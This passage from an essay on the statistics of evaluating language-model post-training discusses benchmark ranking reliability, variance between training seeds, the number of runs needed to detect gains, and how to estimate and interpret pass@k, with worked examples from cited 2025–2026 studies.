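Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. On the nine benchmarks they analyzed in most detail, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153 with unlimited tasks. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, had reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. The data were good enough for that narrower claim because the scaffold was part of what was being ranked.

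Their results on combining benchmarks are the closest to the case of task families, because each benchmark is like one family when the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general. The formula then gains a term that shrinks only as the number of benchmarks grows. They estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while running all nine in full costs more than $47,000.

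In a check against four other benchmarks, the estimates of model ability agreed with the outside rankings better than simple averages did (a mean rank correlation of 0.79 instead of 0.46), although three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

The exact figures are uncertain because the variation between scaffolds is estimated from only two or three scaffolds on each of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the 95% interval for the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The general conclusion is safer because it follows from the formula whenever a scaffold helps some models more than others.

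Reliability also depends on how much the models differ in ability. If a benchmark ranks a varied group of models with a reliability of 0.90, its reliability would fall to 0.69 for a group with half the spread in ability. Two post-training methods applied to the same model usually score much closer together than the models on a public leaderboard, so high reliability on the leaderboard is little evidence that the benchmark can separate the two methods.

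Chen and Hayretci (2026), in *FLAVOURBENCH*, show that even a reliable ranking can leave it uncertain which model is best. Their benchmark has 534 cooking tasks in which a model chooses three of eight ingredients and is scored from a fixed table. For 27 models, they calculated a reliability of 0.936 and estimated that 329 tasks would be enough for 0.90. They drew 5,000 random subsets of 270 tasks, about half of the benchmark. The median correlation between a subset's ranking and the full ranking was 0.95, but the same model came first in only 46.1% of the subsets.

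The two results are compatible because reliability describes the whole ranking. The models' scores range from 47.9 to 65.1, so the ordering of strong and weak models is stable, but the top two are only 0.1 points apart and their order is close to chance. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Chen and Hayretci found significant differences for only 101 of the 351 pairs of models.

They also used the benchmark to test a post-training method, fine-tuning a small model on 270 of the best answers and comparing it with a control that had learned only the answer format. On 84 tasks built around ingredients that did not appear in training, the fine-tuned model scored 13.3 points higher, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 20.3. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new ingredients. But the benchmark's 534 tasks involve only three kinds of decision (substituting an ingredient, pairing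 ingredients and meeting dietary constraints), so even the full set can't show how the gain would vary across other kinds.

### When the chosen families are all that matter

The calculations above assume that researchers want to draw conclusions about families they did not test, which is not always the case. A company may need a model for only six kinds of form, and if it tests all six, no other kinds are relevant. R-bloggers makes the same point about psychology, where treating the stimuli as fixed is not always an error.

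If the claim covers only the six held-out functions, the variance has no family term, and precision depends on the number of instances. With one attempt at each of 1,024 instances and a per-instance variance of 0.25, the 95% interval for the mean gain on those six functions is about ±3 points. For functions in general, the interval is about ±7 points if the standard deviation of the gain across functions is 5 points, and about ±17 if it is 16.

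Treating the six functions as fixed gives a narrower interval, but researchers can then conclude only that one method is better on those six, not that it is better on unseen reasoning tasks. Most studies of generalization hold out whole families to learn about unseen tasks, so a result limited to the six functions is not enough.

One intermediate case is a company that serves the 24 official languages of the European Union and tests 12 of them, chosen at random. Because these are half of the languages it serves, the family part of the standard error is about 30% smaller than it would be for an unlimited number of languages. It would fall to zero if the company tested all 24.

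Another objection is that researchers almost never choose families at random, so a formula for random samples does not apply. Chen and Hayretci note this limitation of their own reliability estimate. Pang and Wang deliberately chose held-out functions that share basic operations with the training functions. This suited their purpose, because a model that fails under these favorable conditions would probably do no better under harder ones, but it makes the six functions a poor sample of functions in general.

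The objection is correct, but it does not justify going back to the smaller standard error. If the chosen families are more similar to one another or to the training tasks than new families would be, the measured spread of the gain will usually be too small, and the mean gain may be biased. Researchers can reduce this problem by listing the kinds of task they want to draw conclusions about before the experiment and choosing the held-out families at random from that list.

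## Variation between training runs

Choosing held-out families at random makes a result about two trained models more general. The result still does not show that rerunning the two training methods would produce similar models, because either checkpoint may come from an unusually good or bad run.

### What repeated evaluation leaves out

The training seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any newly added weights. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the model samples during training. Because the model learns from those answers, an early lucky success changes what it learns next, and two runs of the same method can diverge.

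Evaluating the same checkpoint repeatedly does not measure variation between training runs. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right element of a screenshot. They evaluated one checkpoint three times on different processors and got identical scores, 278 of 510 tasks on one benchmark and 852 of 1,530 on another. When they repeated the reinforcement learning with three seeds, scores on the same two benchmarks ranged over 0.4 and 0.6 points. That spread is small, but repeated evaluation would not have detected a larger one either.

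Comparing checkpoints from one run does not show how much independent runs vary. The checkpoints share a seed, so if that seed led to a poor run, they may all be poor. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns against confusing the spread between independent runs with the variation between successive checkpoints, the sampling error of the test or the variation between prompts. Only the spread between independent runs can determine how many runs a comparison needs.

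### The number of runs

Suppose the true accuracy of a method's models has a standard deviation of s between runs, and researchers train n models with each method. Each method's average then has a variance of s²/n, and the difference between two averages has twice that variance. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference δ again has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × s² / n)

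Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

The number of training runs needed per method is about 15.7 × s² / δ², where s is the standard deviation of scores between runs and δ is the difference to be detected. The formula leaves out the number of problems because it assumes an ideal test on which only the training runs add noise. On a real test, the other terms of the full variance formula add to that noise. If s is 2 points and each method has one run, a test cannot reliably detect a difference below 7.9 points, even with an unlimited number of problems.

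| Spread between runs (s) | Runs per method for 5 points | For 3 points | For 2 points | For 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 | 393 |

The smallest counts in the table are too low because the formula treats s as known. A t-test that estimates s from the same runs needs 6 runs per method rather than 4, and 17 rather than 16.

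Estimates of s can also be too high, because the observed spread between runs includes answer noise. If every run produced a model with checkpoint A's success rates, and each model made one attempt at 100 problems, answer noise alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Researchers need many attempts per problem or many problems before they can attribute a spread of that size to training.

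### Identical runs with very different scores

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compared several datasets and training recipes for fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. It then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the paper had measured.

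Their largest effect was 6.3 points. They calculated that confirming it with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. At 80% power, the counts would be 8 and 30. They lacked the resources for either experiment.

Even these counts are very uncertain, since three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take three runs per method at the lower end and about 400 at the upper end. The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which looks doubtful because two runs are within 0.2 points of each other and the third is more than 7 points lower.

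The low score came mostly from the logic part of the test, where that model scored 35.6 and the other two scored 56.2 and 54.0. If the three parts of the test count equally, logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two runs. The model also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, a new seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labeled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" more often.

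Occasional collapses like this make it hard to compare methods in small studies. Suppose each run of a method has a one-in-three chance of losing 8 points and otherwise scores the same. If researchers train two equally good methods like this three times each, the averages will differ by at least 2.7 points about two times in three. The collapse rate is also hard to estimate, since one collapse in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

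Verma reports a similar spread, about 5 points between runs, from reinforcement learning experiments on one or a few GPUs. The last row of the table above uses this value and gives Verma's budgets of 16, 44 and 99 runs per method for gains of 5, 3 and 2 points. One caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible with three runs, but the table below it rates three runs "suggestive" and 16 "defensible". The formula supports the table's rating, because with a spread of 5 points, three runs per method have a power of about 23% to detect a 5-point difference.

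### Identical runs with similar scores

Other studies found much smaller spreads. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems. They trained three models at each of three settings for how demanding the tests behind the reward were. The standard deviation of the solve rate between seeds was about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model.

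The same training runs differed more in how they failed. On hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter models rewarded on all tests gave incorrect programs 49.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds. Models rewarded only on small tests did so 37.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference of 11.5 points is nearly six standard errors, so three runs per setting are enough to establish it, though they would not have been enough to establish a difference of 3 points.

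*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with VEPO, a variant that encourages the model to find a wider range of correct answers. The researchers trained models with both methods, using the same three seeds, and measured avg@32 on six mathematics benchmarks. VEPO's average gain over GRPO was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The 95% intervals from a paired t-test on the three gains are about 1.8 to 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.5 to 2.9 points for the larger one.

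Fu and colleagues say that three seeds show repeatability but decline to make strong claims about significance. Their caution is reasonable. By Wang's rule of thumb, answer noise alone should give the average gain on these benchmarks a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The observed standard deviations are only 0.2 and 0.3, so the three seeds probably agreed partly by luck.

The average is stable, but gains also differ greatly between benchmarks. For the smaller model, VEPO's gain was 5.9 points on AMC 2023 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025.

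### Why the measurements differ

Larger models may vary less between runs, as they did in the programming experiments, but size cannot be the whole explanation. The model in the Greek experiment has about 36 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues found similar spreads in models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The Greek model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, using about 4 billion parameters at a time. It is unknown whether this routing increases variation between runs.

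A six-benchmark average can look stable even when the individual scores vary between seeds, partly because averaging reduces variation. If changing the seed affected six equally variable benchmarks independently, the standard deviation of their average would be smaller than that of each benchmark by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Averaging helps much less if a bad run lowers every score at once.

The studies also differ in how much of the training they reran. Li Chen and colleagues started all three seeds from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, although their method includes the fine-tuning that produced it. Their spread between seeds therefore reflects only the last stage, and rerunning the whole method could produce a larger spread. They conclude that the spread is smaller than the gap between their best model and every model that skipped reinforcement learning or started it later, but their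 results contradict this. On images like those used in training, their best model and the checkpoint from the fine-tuning stage both scored 76.5%, while the spread between seeds was 0.9 points.

All of these comparisons are unreliable because they use few seeds. With normally distributed scores, three runs underestimate the true spread by half or more 22% of the time. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.4 and 0.5 points. If two studies had the same true spread, three runs in each would give estimates that far apart only about 3% of the time.

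A study with only three runs per method can miss occasional collapses. If a method collapses in one run out of ten, all three runs will succeed 73% of the time, and the study will report a small spread. Three close scores are good evidence that most runs are similar, but they do little to rule out occasional collapses.

Researchers can estimate the spread between runs more precisely by pooling it over several methods, provided that the methods' results vary by similar amounts from run to run. With three runs of one method, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the spread is more than six times the estimate. Pooling three runs from each of three methods lowers it to 2.2 times the estimate.

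### Adding seed variance to an interval over problems

Most published intervals account only for variation from the choice of problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. In one experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and compared plain reinforcement learning with several variants that gave the model extra help during training. Plain reinforcement learning was run with two seeds and each variant with one. The test had 87 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each.

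One variant added hints to the training prompts. It scored 0.9 points above the first plain run, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 3.2, and 1.9 points above the second, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.9. Compared with the second run alone, the improvement from hints looks almost statistically significant. But the intervals come from resampling the problems, so they don't account for variation between plain runs.

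Yang therefore added the variance between the two plain runs and estimated the smallest detectable effect at about 3 points. By that standard, the hints have no demonstrated benefit. Another variant, trained on a teacher model's solutions, scored 5.2 and 4.1 points below the two plain runs, and both gaps exceed 3 points. Plain reinforcement learning raised the score by 9.8 points in the first run, also far above the threshold.

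A rough calculation suggests that a true difference of 3 points is too small to detect with 80% power. The intervals over problems imply a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the two plain runs differ by about 1 point. Adding the variances gives a combined standard error of √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.6 points. A measured difference of 3 points would then be just significant, but a true difference would have to be about 4.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

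The allowance for variation between seeds is also very uncertain. Two runs that differ by 1 point are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.3 to more than 20 points. Yang's correction is still better than an interval computed only over problems, which assumes no variation between seeds.

### The precedent in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers who train neural networks to play games and control simulated robots met the same problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed significantly, so a paper could have presented them as results from an old method and an improved one.

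Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, applied power analysis to such experiments. They recommended Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, because the bootstrap gave too many false positives with few seeds. They also warned that a small pilot study tends to underestimate the spread, so researchers should plan for more runs than the formula gives.

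Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They drew small samples from these runs to show how much published comparisons could change with a handful of seeds. They recommended that researchers report intervals and use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

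Discarding extreme scores makes an average more stable, but it also changes what the average measures. In the Greek experiment, the base model scored 77.2. The median of the three fine-tuned models was 76.2, or 1 point lower, while their mean was 73.8, or 3.4 points lower. The median is more relevant to a developer who can train several models and discard a collapsed one, while the mean is more relevant to someone who can train only once. Researchers should choose between them before seeing the scores, because either choice could favor a particular method.

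These earlier algorithms usually started from random weights, whereas post-training starts from a model that already solves many of the problems, so post-training runs should vary less. They did in the programming and VEPO experiments, but the Greek experiment shows that starting from a pretrained model does not guarantee less variation.

### When researchers can afford only one run

Repeating training runs can take a lot of compute. One of the 32-billion-parameter runs by Zheng and colleagues used 256 H100 graphics processors for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 processor-hours. If the spread between runs is 0.5 points, detecting a 1-point difference with a t-test takes six runs per method, or about 135,000 processor-hours across both methods. If the spread is 5 points, detecting even a 5-point difference takes 17 runs per method, or about 380,000 processor-hours.

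The objection is persuasive for the largest models, but researchers sometimes use it too readily. Zheng and colleagues repeated their 32-billion-parameter runs, with three seeds for each of three reward settings. When researchers can't repeat runs of a large model, they can repeat the comparison on a smaller one to see whether the difference recurs. The smaller model's results may vary by a different amount between runs, so they don't directly give an error bar for the large model.

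A more stable training procedure also reduces the number of runs needed. Verma found that training with weights stored in 4 bits had about a third of the spread of the 16-bit version, which reduced one budget from 56 runs to about 7. The change is worthwhile only if 4-bit runs can be used to answer the same research question. Verma's later checks did not support a claim, based on a single seed, that the 4-bit version matched the 16-bit version's quality.

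Researchers can also use runs they would do anyway as repeated measurements. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares 15 separately trained models to estimate the effect of adding a second training phase. The estimated effect was 6.9 points (p = 0.0008), which is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds but much better supported than a difference between two single runs. The models also differed in their data and other details, so the estimate describes the second phase's effect across those differences.

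Yang's study of released models uses a similar kind of repetition, comparing 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. In 16 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the token limit used in training. In all 16, the trained model's finished answers to physics problems were correct more often than the starting model's. This consistency is good evidence that this kind of training improves accuracy on finished answers, although the 16 comparisons involve only seven starting models and so are not fully independent. The study cannot be used to rank the methods, because each has only one run.

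A single run can support a claim about a method if the effect is much larger than any plausible spread. The difference between single runs of two methods has to exceed about 2.8 times the spread to be significant, which is 1.4 points for a spread of 0.5 and 14 points for a spread of 5. When researchers compare a trained model with its own starting model, only one training run contributes noise, so the threshold is about twice the spread. Researchers have to estimate the spread from other experiments and should say which ones they used.

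Some effects are so large that variation between training runs hardly matters. Before fine-tuning, the model in the Greek experiment did not reason in Greek on any of 1,000 Greek questions. The fine-tuned models did so on more than 97% of them, and the result barely changed between seeds. One run would have been enough to detect that change, but not to confirm a 3-point difference in accuracy.

Verma also accepts a single seed for some measurements, such as a system's speed over repeated batches, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. Those two claims depend on what other training runs would do. A company only choosing between two finished models needs no further training runs and can spend its whole budget on problems and attempts.

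## pass@k and averages over repeated attempts

Making extra attempts is usually easier than adding problems or training runs, so many papers report scores based on dozens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. The score is either avg@k, the accuracy averaged over k attempts at each problem, or pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability x on each attempt, its expected avg@k on that problem is x for any k. Its expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − x)^k, because (1 − x)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail.

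Average accuracy and pass@k can show different gaps between the same two models. Checkpoints A and B from the earlier table of ten problems have average accuracies of 40% and 50%. Their pass@8 is 72% and 78%, and both have a pass@64 of 80%. Each solves eight of the ten problems at least occasionally (B never solves problem 8 and A never solves problem 9), so B's 10-point advantage disappears with enough attempts.

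### The unbiased estimator

One way to measure pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and count the problems with a success. Making n attempts, with n larger than k, gives a more precise estimate. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k attempts that one can choose from n. If c of the n attempts are correct, a group contains no correct attempt only when all its members come from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore:

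pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Researchers estimate pass@k for each problem and average the estimates over the problems. If one of four attempts at a problem is correct, three of the six possible pairs of attempts include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

The estimate is unbiased, or right on average. Each group is a fair sample of k attempts and fails with probability (1 − x)^k, so the average over all groups has the correct expected value. Simply replacing x with c/n in 1 − (1 − x)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. In the example, it gives 0.44.

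At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the same as avg@n. At k = n there is only one group, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A problem with one correct answer then counts as much as a problem with 200. For any k, a problem with exactly one correct answer among n attempts scores k/n. With 256 attempts, that is 0.25 for pass@64, 0.5 for pass@128 and 1 for pass@256.

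Some researchers draw random groups of answers instead of using the formula. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 128 answers per question, drew k of them at random, and averaged the results of 100 such draws. Averaging reduces the noise from the random draws, but not the noise in the 128 answers, because every draw uses the same set.

### Rare successes

At large k, the score depends mostly on problems that a model almost never solves.

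| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 92% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one of 30 problems from 1% to 2%. Average accuracy rises by 0.03 percentage points and pass@64 by 0.8 points. If training instead raises the rate on one problem from 50% to 90%, average accuracy rises by 1.3 points and pass@64 does not change.

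Rare successes are also hard to measure. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 64 attempts in a row about half the time. When k = n, the problem scores 0 if every attempt fails and 1 if even one succeeds, so its score depends largely on chance.

There is a simple formula for the resulting answer noise. Let q be the probability of at least one success in k attempts at a problem. With exactly k attempts, the problem scores 1 or 0, and the variance is q(1 − q). Since 1 − q is (1 − x)^k, this equals:

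q(1 − q) = (1 − x)^k − (1 − x)^(2k)

The right-hand side is the amount by which pass@2k exceeds pass@k on that problem. Averaging over the problems gives:

answer variance of pass@k = (pass@2k − pass@k) / number of problems

So pass@k is noisy wherever its curve is still rising steeply, while the answer variance of avg@k always shrinks as k grows. On 30 problems with checkpoint A's mix of success rates, answer noise gives a standard error of 2.2 points for avg@8 and 4.3 points for pass@8.

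Pass@k can separate two models better than an average does, even when it is noisier, because the difference it measures can also be larger. Suppose two models each solve 15 problems half the time, and on another 15 problems the better model succeeds 2% of the time and the other 1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the expected difference is 0.4 standard errors on avg@64 and 1.5 on pass@64, since the easier problems add noise to the average but none to pass@64. If the better model were better only on the easier problems, pass@64 would miss the difference.

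### Measured noise on AIME

Chen, Yang and colleagues report that the standard error of average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 1.8 points with 16 attempts per problem, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. Answer noise should fall with the square root of the number of attempts, from 1.8 to 1.3 and then 0.9, which is close to the reported figures.

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured the noise in pass@1 and pass@8. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to comment on each step of its own reasoning, then sampled 128 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem and split them into 16 evaluations of eight attempts per problem. Across evaluations, pass@1 had a mean of 27.7% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while pass@8 had a mean of 56.5% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points. On their AMC set of 83 problems, the standard deviations were 0.9 points for pass@1 and 1.8 points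 for pass@8.

The paper's main results come from a single evaluation of eight attempts, so they should be read with these figures in mind. Training raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 27.9% and pass@8 from 43.3% to 56.7%. If the starting model's scores are equally noisy, the pass@1 gain is 3.7 standard errors, while the pass@8 gain is only 1.7, although it is larger in points. The same trained model scored 63.3% on pass@8 with a prompt that did not ask for the comments. That is 6.6 points higher, but the difference is only two problems and less than one standard error.

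Xu and colleagues could have estimated pass@8 much more precisely from the attempts they had already made. Averaging the 16 evaluations reduces the standard error due to answer noise from 5.5 points to 5.5/√16, or 1.4 points, and applying the unbiased estimator to all 128 attempts is at least as precise.

None of these standard errors includes problem noise, which more attempts at the same 30 problems cannot reduce. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 78.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.3% for OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a distilled model. If each average has a standard error of 0.7 points, the 2.3-point lead is 2.3 standard errors and looks significant. Including problem noise of 2.4 points, the value for checkpoints A and B, reduces the lead to 0.9 standard errors. The lead on AIME 2025 was 4.4 points, and the average lead over both years is about 1.8 standard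 errors with problem noise included. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite such leads as evidence that reinforcement learning can reach higher accuracy than distillation, but the evidence from these 60 problems is suggestive at best.

### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of average accuracy. They give the success rate on each problem a uniform prior. After c correct answers in n attempts, the posterior mean for that problem is:

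m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

The model's score is the average of m over all problems. The method also handles graded answers, such as partial credit, by giving each grade a weight. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the variance of the score is:

variance = (average of m(1 − m)) / ((n + 3) × number of problems)

This variance includes only answer noise, so for a fixed set of problems it falls to zero as the number of attempts grows. If a model always solves 15 of 30 problems and always fails the other 15, the formula gives a standard error of 0.2 points around a score of 50% after 80 attempts at each problem. The standard error for the model's performance on similar problems in general is 9.1 points, so the formula's interval is far too narrow for any claim beyond these 30 problems.

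Hariri and colleagues support their intervals by citing Bowyer and colleagues, who found that Bayesian intervals have good coverage on small benchmarks. But Bowyer and colleagues treated each problem as a fresh draw, so their intervals included the noise from sampling problems. Their finding does not carry over to intervals that hold the problems fixed.

They also use two different rules for deciding that one model is better. They generally recommend declaring no winner while the two intervals overlap, which is strict. In their rankings, however, they separate neighboring models once the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors (a two-sided p-value of 0.10).

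The ranking experiments compared the Bayesian score with pass@2, pass@4, pass@8 and several variants. The researchers ran each model 80 times on every problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and a Brown University contest. They then measured how many attempts each score needed before its ranking of 11 models matched the final ranking and kept matching it. The Bayesian score needed 44 attempts on average on HMMT and 27 on the Brown contest, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49, respectively. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking did not always settle within 80 attempts.

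The comparison favors the Bayesian score by design. With a uniform prior, the score equals 1/(n + 2) plus n/(n + 2) times avg@n, so it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The standard for comparison was the final ranking by avg@80, and in the paper's simulations it was the true ranking by average success rate. The experiments therefore show that average accuracy is better than pass@k at identifying which model has the higher average accuracy. They do not show that pass@k is a poor measure of how many problems a model can solve in k attempts.

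Detecting a small difference between models can take many attempts even when the problems are fixed. In one simulation, two models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. After 80 attempts per problem, the Bayesian score ranked them correctly 84% of the time. It took about 285 attempts per problem, or more than 8,500 answers from each model, for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. Another 30 problems might well reverse the ranking.

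Hariri and colleagues suggest that earlier results could serve as a prior. For example, a base model's answers could be used as the prior when evaluating its fine-tuned version. In their simulations, a few earlier attempts per problem improved rankings based on little new data, but too many made later rankings worse. The idea offers little help in choosing between two post-training methods applied to the same model, because both would get the same prior, which pulls their scores toward the base model's by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

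### Whether reinforcement learning widens what a model can solve

Researchers have used pass@k curves to argue about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that when k is large, base models catch up in pass@k with the versions trained by reinforcement learning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach.

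Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and made 512 attempts per problem with the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The table also gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
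|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

At k = 256, the smaller base model leads its trained counterpart by 0.2 points, or less than a third of a problem, and the larger one leads by 1.5 points, or about two problems. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of about ±5 points for another comparison on the same problems at the same k. The results are good evidence that the trained models' lead shrinks, since the smaller trained model's lead falls from more than 9 points to nothing, but they don't show that the base models overtake the trained ones. The base models' curves are still rising more steeply at k = 256, so a real crossing may lie just beyond it, though this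 is an extrapolation.

A crossing counts as evidence only if the paired interval for the difference at a large k excludes zero in the base model's favor. With noise like Zhang's, this takes a lead of about 5 points on 120 problems, or 10 points on 30. Researchers should choose k beforehand, because checking every k makes a chance reversal more likely to turn up. They should also make several times as many attempts as k, so that the result does not depend on whether a model happened to solve a few problems once. Because the claim is about a training method, the reversal must also recur in new training runs.

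Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would give a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Real models do not guess this way, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to hit the right one with faulty reasoning. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang's smaller base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Part of the base model's rise at large k could therefore come from guessing, and checking the reasoning behind its rare successes would show how much.

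Chen, Yang and colleagues replied to the original claim partly with programming problems, where a correct answer is much harder to guess. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of contest programming problems, their trained 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model from k = 1 to k = 1,024. They also counted 23 problems there that the trained model solved and the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. That difference would be statistically significant even if the trained model had failed ten others that the starting model solved. On AIME 2024, they counted only three such gains. Three wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.25, and failing a problem 64 times does not show that the starting model could never solve it.

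The two sides tested different training recipes. Zhang's models started reinforcement learning directly from pretraining, while Chen and Yang's started from distilled models and trained in several stages. One recipe can produce lasting gains while the lead from another vanishes, so neither result shows what reinforcement learning does in general.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a trained model's curve can understate what it learned. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. With the smaller models, this hybrid reached 67.5% at k = 256. It led the trained model by 6.1 points (interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (interval −0.3 to 10.7), though the lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. The hybrid runs both models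 at every step, so equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no finite k can reveal everything a model can solve.

### A lead of two to four problems

Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, designed a training method to improve pass@k at large k. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct answer to a problem the same credit, so a common kind of solution gets more credit in total than a rare one. Their variant, Cue-GRPO, sorts correct answers by the mathematical operations they use and gives more credit to the rarer kinds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method using three seeds, then sampled 256 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

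| Seed | pass@1, Cue-GRPO | pass@1, GRPO | Solved in 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO | Solved in 256 attempts, GRPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 42 problems | 39 | 3 |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 47 problems | 43 | 4 |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 42 problems | 40 | 2 |

Each model made 256 attempts per problem, so pass@256 only counts the problems it solved at least once. In the main run, with seed 42, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO did not, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO did not (p = 0.39 on the exact paired test). Cue-GRPO gave only 12 correct answers across its eight problems, and GRPO gave six across its four. Cue-GRPO must therefore have solved at least four of its eight exactly once in 256 attempts. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a repeat of the evaluation.

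Between 128 and 256 attempts, pass@k in the main run rose by 7.5 points for Cue-GRPO and 6.1 for GRPO. If another doubling raised both curves by the same amounts again, the formula for answer noise would give the lead a standard error of roughly 3.9 points, or 3.5 problems. The observed lead of four problems is only slightly larger.

Cue-GRPO leads on all three seeds, by 3, 4 and 2 problems, and a paired t-test gives p = 0.035. The p-value is this low because the leads vary so little, with a standard deviation of one problem. Answer noise alone should produce a standard deviation of about 3.2, in which case three leads would be this close together only about one time in eleven. With a standard deviation of 3.2, the average lead of three problems is 1.6 standard errors, before allowing for any variation between training runs. A Llama model trained with Cue-GRPO also solved three more problems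 than its GRPO counterpart, which adds some support. The method may well work, but these results do not establish that it does.

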